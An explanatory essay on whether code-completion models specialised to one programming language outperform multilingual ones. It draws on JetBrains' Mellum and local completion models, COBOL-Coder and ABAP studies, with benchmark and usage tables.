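*Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes the first Mellum model, which JetBrains built for this task. JetBrains trained the 4-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 4 trillion tokens, mainly code in many languages, with some Wikipedia text to help it complete comments. Pretraining took about 14 days on 256 H100 processors. At the $2 per processor-hour that Erdil assumes, this would cost roughly $170,000, far less than the $40 million that Thomson Reuters spent on its legal model. JetBrains started from scratch partly because many open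 models had restrictive licences or undisclosed training data, and because models built for conversation were slow and didn't reliably return plain code.

After pretraining, the researchers trained the model in two shorter stages. They first finetuned it to fill realistic gaps, such as a missing function body, using related files from the same project. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse completions so that it would prefer the better ones. They ran both stages once with only Python data and once with data from many languages. The resulting models are the same size and cost the same to run, so comparing them is the closest available test of whether a programmer who uses only Python would benefit from a Python model.

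JetBrains tested the models by having them fill gaps in code from real projects that it had kept out of the training data. It scored each suggestion by the proportion that came before the first line with no match in the original code, so a score of 1 is perfect. For suggestions of several lines, this score agreed with people's judgements of usefulness much better than exact matching did.

| Language of the test | Pretrained only | Python finetuning | All-language finetuning | Python, both stages | All languages, both stages |
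|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Java | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Kotlin | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| JavaScript | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| C++ | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| C# | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Go | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| PHP | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

After finetuning, the two versions were equally good at Python. After the second stage, the all-language version was better at Python and everything else. The Python version had also improved greatly in languages missing from both of its later stages, such as Kotlin, where it rose from 0.48 to 0.64. In these stages the model evidently learned mostly how to complete code, which examples in any language could teach it. The all-language version presumably had more examples, which may be why it did better.

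The specialist does better on public tests of Python. On HumanEval-Infilling, which checks completed code by running it, the Python version solved 56.1% of the tasks after finetuning and the all-language version solved 55.9%. After the second stage, the scores were 56.5% and 53.8%. On RepoBench, which tests whether a model can predict the next line in a project, JetBrains reports 29.9% for the finetuned Python version, compared with 28.7% in *Mellum-4b-sft-all*, its description of the all-language version. A Python programmer might gain a percentage point or two from the specialist, or lose a little, depending on which test is closest to their work.

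Both versions were pretrained on many languages, so the experiment doesn't test a model trained only on Python. JetBrains first released only Python and Kotlin versions and added the all-language one later, according to its *What’s New with Mellum* (2025).

Specialising in the task had a much larger effect than specialising in a language. The best all-language Mellum averaged 0.69 on JetBrains' test, compared with 0.62 for the 5.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder and 0.19 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The other two are also coding models, but JetBrains hadn't trained them to recognise where a suggestion should stop. Larger Qwen models did worse, with scores falling from 0.29 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.19 at 7 billion. Pavlichenko and colleagues suspect that the larger ones wrote past the end of the gap they were meant to fill. On HumanEval-Infilling, DeepSeek-Coder solved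 75.5% of the tasks, far more than any version of Mellum. Mellum's advantage on JetBrains' test seems to come from fitting its suggestions to the editor rather than from better programming.

### A separate small model for each language

The programmer on Hacker News wanted to load one small model for Python and another for Zig. JetBrains has offered something similar since 2023, though not for Zig. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 100 million parameters, trained from scratch on Python alone, that runs on the user's computer. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up 0.2 gigabytes. JetBrains soon added other languages, and the feature now has millions of users.

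The researchers deleted comments from the training data because such a small model has no capacity to spare for English. They also replaced the spaces at the start of each line with two markers, one for entering a block of code and one for leaving it. Python uses indentation to group lines, so the vocabulary would otherwise have filled up with copies of the same phrase at different depths. After this change, a single token can stand for a phrase as long as "for i in range(", so the model needs fewer steps to write a line.

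In a controlled trial, Python users who had the model produced 1.3 times as much of their code by completion as users who had only the editor's standard single-word suggestions. The trial shows that a tiny single-language model is useful, but not whether a model of the same size trained on several languages would have been worse. Research on small models suggests that it would, since extra languages harm small models most.

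Pavlichenko and colleagues report figures from ordinary use for these local models and for an online version of Mellum about 40 times as large. The share of code written by completion includes code from the editor's standard suggestions. The acceptance rate is the proportion of displayed suggestions that programmers accept.

| Language | Share of code, local | Share of code, online | Acceptance, local | Acceptance, online |
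|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25% | 39% | 26% | 34% |
| Java | 42% | 49% | 34% | 34% |
| Kotlin | 32% | 45% | 28% | 31% |
| Go | 37% | 46% | 42% | 38% |
| PHP | 31% | 45% | 32% | 31% |

The online model wrote more of the code in every language, but programmers accepted suggestions from the tiny local models about as often as the online model's in Java and PHP, and more often in Go. The people who chose each service may differ, and the models differ in size as well as breadth, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation. It does show that a single-language model with a fortieth of the parameters can be good enough for daily use if it only has to finish a line.

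JetBrains' choices suggest that the case for one language per model weakens as models grow. According to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), JetBrains uses a small model for each language in local completion, while its larger online models each handle a group of similar languages. Mellum 2 covers all of software engineering. In 2024, JetBrains offered local completion for nine languages, including CSS, which styles web pages. The programmer's idea of loading models as needed is also in use. According to JetBrains' *IntelliJ IDEA 2026.2 Help*, the editor comes with models for Java and Kotlin, and users download those for JavaScript and some other languages separately.

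However, none of these local models could replace the assistant the programmer was worried about losing. A model trained without English can't follow a request to fix a bug.

### COBOL, ABAP and the question of private data

Specialised models have their best opportunity in languages with little public code, but in those languages it is also hard to tell why a specialised model succeeds. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and Yang (2026) finetuned a model on COBOL, using a compiler to check the training programs and filtering examples by similarity. When the model translated Java programs into COBOL, 34.9% of its first attempts were correct. In a survey, experienced COBOL developers said its code was more reliably structured than code from general models and closer to the way large companies write COBOL.

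COBOL-Coder concentrates on one language, but it was also trained on carefully selected COBOL that may be missing from a general model's training data. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't show how much each difference affects performance. A test that separates the effects would add the same COBOL programs to a general model's training and then compare it with COBOL-Coder.

Cohere's code specialist and its general model, Command A, drew on the same COBOL data, but the specialist was still clearly better at COBOL. Concentrating on code seems to help even when the data is the same, although Cohere's averaging also weakened what the specialist had learned. Giagnorio and colleagues found with MoonBit that new data can bring larger gains.

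Most COBOL programs are private, so a bank could train a model on code that no public model was trained on. That model would probably be better at COBOL than any the bank could download, but the advantage would come from owning the code. The bank could get much of the same benefit by further training a general model on a mixture of its own code and other text, as Thomson Reuters did with legal documents.

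Developers can also improve results in a rare language without training a model. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) studies models that write ABAP, the language of SAP's business software, and then revise their programs using the compiler's error messages. SAP has reported using constrained decoding for ABAP, which stops a model from choosing tokens that would break the language's rules. Both methods supply knowledge of these rules from outside the model, so they work with general models as well as specialised ones.
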